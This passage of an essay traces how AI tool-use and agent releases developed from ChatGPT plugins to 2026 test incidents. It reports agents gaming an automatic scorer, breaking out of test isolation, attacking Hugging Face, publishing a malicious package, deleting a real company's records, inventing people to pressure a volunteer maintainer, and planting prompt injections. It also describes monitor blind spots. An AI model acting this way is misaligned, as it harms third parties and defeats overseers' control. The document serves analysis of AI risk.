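OpenAI partly answered this in its statement. It accepted that the risks of a future model might become unacceptable, and said it might then test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users or release only the model's outputs. It left the criteria to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge severe risks. So the two sides were closer than the argument about smooth progress suggests. The remaining question was whether OpenAI would recognise when the risks had become unacceptable and act on it.

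Mowshowitz doubted that. He thought OpenAI released models mainly because it was good business, and that the safety argument happened to support the same decision for the time being. He also thought OpenAI was considering too few of the effects of a release. The most important effect of ChatGPT's release was to start a rush of money and attention into AI. Watching how customers use a product won't reveal that kind of effect, or whether a launch has got other companies into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready.

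Readers had argued about a blunter version of OpenAI's case in the comments on Mowshowitz's original essay on plugins. One of them disliked the race to make money from these models but thought that, since companies were going to race anyway, it was better for the models to be "terribly broken" in public, so that people would learn how hard they are to steer while the stakes were low.

Another reader doubted that anyone would learn the right thing. OpenAI already knew about as much as the public was likely to find out, and it was going ahead. A long run of privacy breaches and petty vandalism might just get people used to them. Knowledge would also stop helping at some point if nobody could steer the models or if other people steered them badly. A third reader asked how long the stakes would stay low, and admitted that they had once expected general AI in 10 to 15 years but now had no idea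 when it would arrive.

The first reader was right that public failures can make a company act. OpenAI removed Chat with Code within hours of it reaching a front page, after months in which private reports had achieved little. But OpenAI removed only that plugin that day, and instructions on web pages could still trigger the others.

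## What later tool-using systems showed

In March 2023 OpenAI's browser could request a page but not submit a form. Mowshowitz wondered how long that restriction would last, and it remained in place for 22 months.

### From reading pages to using them

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Operator used a web browser by looking at screenshots, moving a cursor and typing. Unlike a plugin, it did not depend on a company's API, so it could try almost anything a website let a user do.

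OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tested risks and safeguards, described what had replaced the old restriction. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to reverse. Plugin developers had had to build their own confirmation steps, but OpenAI trained Operator itself to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. In a test of 607 risky tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. It refused some tasks outright, such as trading shares. On email sites, a "watch mode" paused the work whenever the user went inactive or left the page. A separate model scanned the screen for injected instructions.

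OpenAI published no error rates for plugins, but it did publish them for Operator. It tested the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm actions cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The test was small and OpenAI chose the tasks, but readers could see what had gone wrong.

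OpenAI first released Operator to a small group of users. In March 2025 it offered the underlying model to selected developers through the API and warned that this brought extra risks, because developers could change the model's instructions, run it outside a browser and automate spam on a larger scale. In 2023 Leike and others had said that plugins added little because the API already existed, but Operator came out before its model was available through the API.

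In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent that combined tools it had once kept apart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists Operator's browser, a research tool, a terminal for running code and connections to outside sources such as Google Drive. Unlike the 2023 code sandbox, the terminal had some network access, though it was limited. The agent could read a user's private files and visit a stranger's website, a combination much like the pair of plugins that Rehberger had used to steal an email.

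In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode works in the user's own browser, which may already be logged in to their email and bank. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI offered a logged-out mode, kept watch mode for sensitive sites and set up a rapid-response system to block attacks. Within days, users were posting examples of successful prompt injections.

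Mowshowitz was right to suspect that the restrictions would loosen. OpenAI added safeguards each time it loosened them, but of a different kind. The 2023 limit on forms held regardless of any instructions on a web page. Most of the later protections depend on a model detecting that something is wrong, which it usually does.

### Who was following whom

Hendrycks had feared that plugins would set a precedent for OpenAI's rivals, but Anthropic released an agent before OpenAI did. The Decoder reported in January 2025 that concerns about prompt injection had apparently delayed OpenAI's agent, Operator, and that the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing its own without proper safeguards. The news of the delay was second-hand, and Zaremba was talking about a competitor.

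So Anthropic was not simply following OpenAI by then. The episode fits the collective action problem better, because OpenAI apparently waited while a competitor did not, and then released Operator later that month although The Decoder saw no reliable defence against prompt injection. Plugins may still have helped start the race in 2023. The events of 2025 can't show whether they did, because by then every company had other reasons to build agents.

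### Prompt injection after two more years

In the same system card, OpenAI reported tests on 31 situations in which injected text had worked against some earlier version of the model. The injected text succeeded in 62% of them with no protection, 47% with written instructions to be careful, and 23% against the finished model.

Those percentages do not measure how likely a malicious web page is to succeed against an ordinary user. OpenAI chose the cases because they had worked before, and some were harmless. Its staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one that truly concerned them, which the separate monitor caught.

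OpenAI tested that monitor on 77 injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions. The monitor missed one, and it wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. Earlier, after one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI had taken a day to raise the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99%. That was far quicker than the eight months OpenAI took to act on the image leak, but the 79% rate suggests how much a monitor can miss when someone tries a new attack.

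Moving Operator to the newer, better o3 model helped less than one might expect. OpenAI reran the same test and reported 20% instead of 23%, a difference of about one case out of 31. The company called the monitor, which had not changed, its primary layer of defence.

Willison had read about these protections when Operator came out and was sceptical. He expected all kinds of new attacks to work once the rest of the world began trying. He advised people to start a fresh session for each task and to enter their payment details themselves at the checkout.

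By December 2025 OpenAI had stopped suggesting that prompt injection would go away. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. The model tested each injection in a simulator, which showed how the agent would respond and its private reasoning, then revised the attack before trying it for real. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

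OpenAI then trained Atlas against the attacks it had found and gave every user the updated model. This was iterative deployment at a much faster pace than with plugins, and partly ahead of real attackers. But OpenAI did not report how often the attacks worked before or after the update. It also advised users to stay logged out where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to deal with their email as it saw fit. Users who follow this advice will be safer but will lose much of the agent's usefulness.

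In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), outside experts called the risk "a feature not a bug". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps a public record of AI incidents, classed the problem as a hazard in *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025). This meant that it could plausibly lead to harm, but the coverage had reported no specific harm. Greshake and colleagues had identified a real and lasting weakness in early 2023, but almost three years later there was still little public evidence that criminals were using it against ordinary ChatGPT users.

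### A hacking campaign through a coding agent

Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety had also worried about what jailbroken models could do with tools. In November 2025, Anthropic described something close to this in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the agent then carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few important decisions.

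Only a few of the break-in attempts succeeded. Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

The security blogger mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had shared no hard technical data that would let others investigate. The blogger also asked why Chinese attackers who wanted secrecy would choose Claude Code when they had plenty of Chinese models. Outsiders could not see the customer conversations that Anthropic could, so the 80 to 90% figure depends on Anthropic's own account.

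If the account is broadly right, it is the best evidence that selling an agent can help an attacker. The blogger's question also matters here because, if the group could have used another model, keeping Claude Code off the market would have hindered the group only to the extent that Claude was better than the alternative.

### Real break-ins during tests

The most alarming incidents of 2026 happened while companies and a government institute were testing models, not while subscribers were using consumer products.

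In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to talk to each other, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR with help from the safety group Redwood Research. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

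Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the test accidentally included broken ones. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Some recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their assignment. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but attacked in case the scorer checked how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

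The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, for much of the reading. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), added in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they had not examined the extent of the breach or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Another, Ajeya Cotra, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

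Anthropic had four incidents of its own. It found three by reviewing 141,006 test runs and the fourth in a later search. In each, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records.

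Anthropic at first thought these were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that everything was a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

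The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on to measure what models could do with a human attacker's resources, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. The model also attempted indirect prompt injection itself, planting instructions where it thought other AI systems might read and follow them.

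AISI found no real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Its researchers later recreated the situation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models.

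### What a later launch would have changed

These cases support the critics' basic point about tools. A model that can only write will write something wrong if it misjudges its situation. Opus 4.7 was connected to the internet, and its misjudgement caused a real company to lose some of its records.

These incidents lend much less support to the argument that OpenAI should have launched later. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype "not intended for release". Anthropic was running its usual pre-release checks, and AISI was testing models in a form that nobody could buy. All of this could have happened even if OpenAI had never sold a plugin or an agent. A company that delays a launch out of caution will probably run more such tests, which are dangerous if the test environment is insecure.

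Anthropic also found that the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three main incidents, so in this respect the public product was better protected than the laboratory. But one newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation misled it.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought people were treating different failures as the same. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic had connected its models by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored", he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

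The critics' argument about habits holds up better than their argument about the launch date. AISI's explanation of its mistake is close to the Center for AI Safety's warning about routine connections. The institute had routinely allowed open internet access in its cyber testing, which seemed an acceptable risk with weaker models, and it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Nobody has traced this habit to ChatGPT plugins, though, and testers had their own reason to allow internet access.

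### Useful work, and the disasters that did not happen

When developers got access to Operator's model in March 2025, it completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary work on a computer, and OpenAI recommended human supervision. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, single runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. These runs show how much longer an agent could now work, though they don't measure benefit, given what the models were doing.

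The investigations give a better idea of how much people had come to rely on these systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed to merit closer attention. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's API credits. No team could have read that much by hand. But Anthropic's first search, which also relied on an agent, had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

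Plugins caused no catastrophe before OpenAI closed the plugin store in 2024, but so few people had used them that this is only weak evidence they were safe.

The Center's fear that tools would help a model carry out the steps towards a biological weapon did not come true with Operator either. In OpenAI's tests for this, the agent succeeded in 1% of attempts and failed largely because it misread long strings of letters in screenshots. The result was reassuring about Operator, but such errors are unlikely to protect anyone from later models.

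### What OpenAI held back

In 2023, OpenAI promised to become more cautious as its models improved. It had several occasions to act on that promise in 2026, though it did not choose all of them. In June, the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

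After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed model development before the point of release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, the company said it was concerned by the attack and by early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

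On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also driven the agents in July.

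Mowshowitz had doubted that OpenAI would recognise when to stop, but it did stop, at least for one model, over the kind of behaviour that makes tools dangerous. However, OpenAI was judging the model by its own standard, and it was under pressure because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The decision also came more than two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

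On 18 November, OpenAI set out its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now wants to contain models in sandboxes during research, monitor them closely when its own staff use them, and add protections against misuse and misalignment when the public gets access. This plan starts while a model is still inside OpenAI, earlier than the staged release of plugins, which began with the first outside users.
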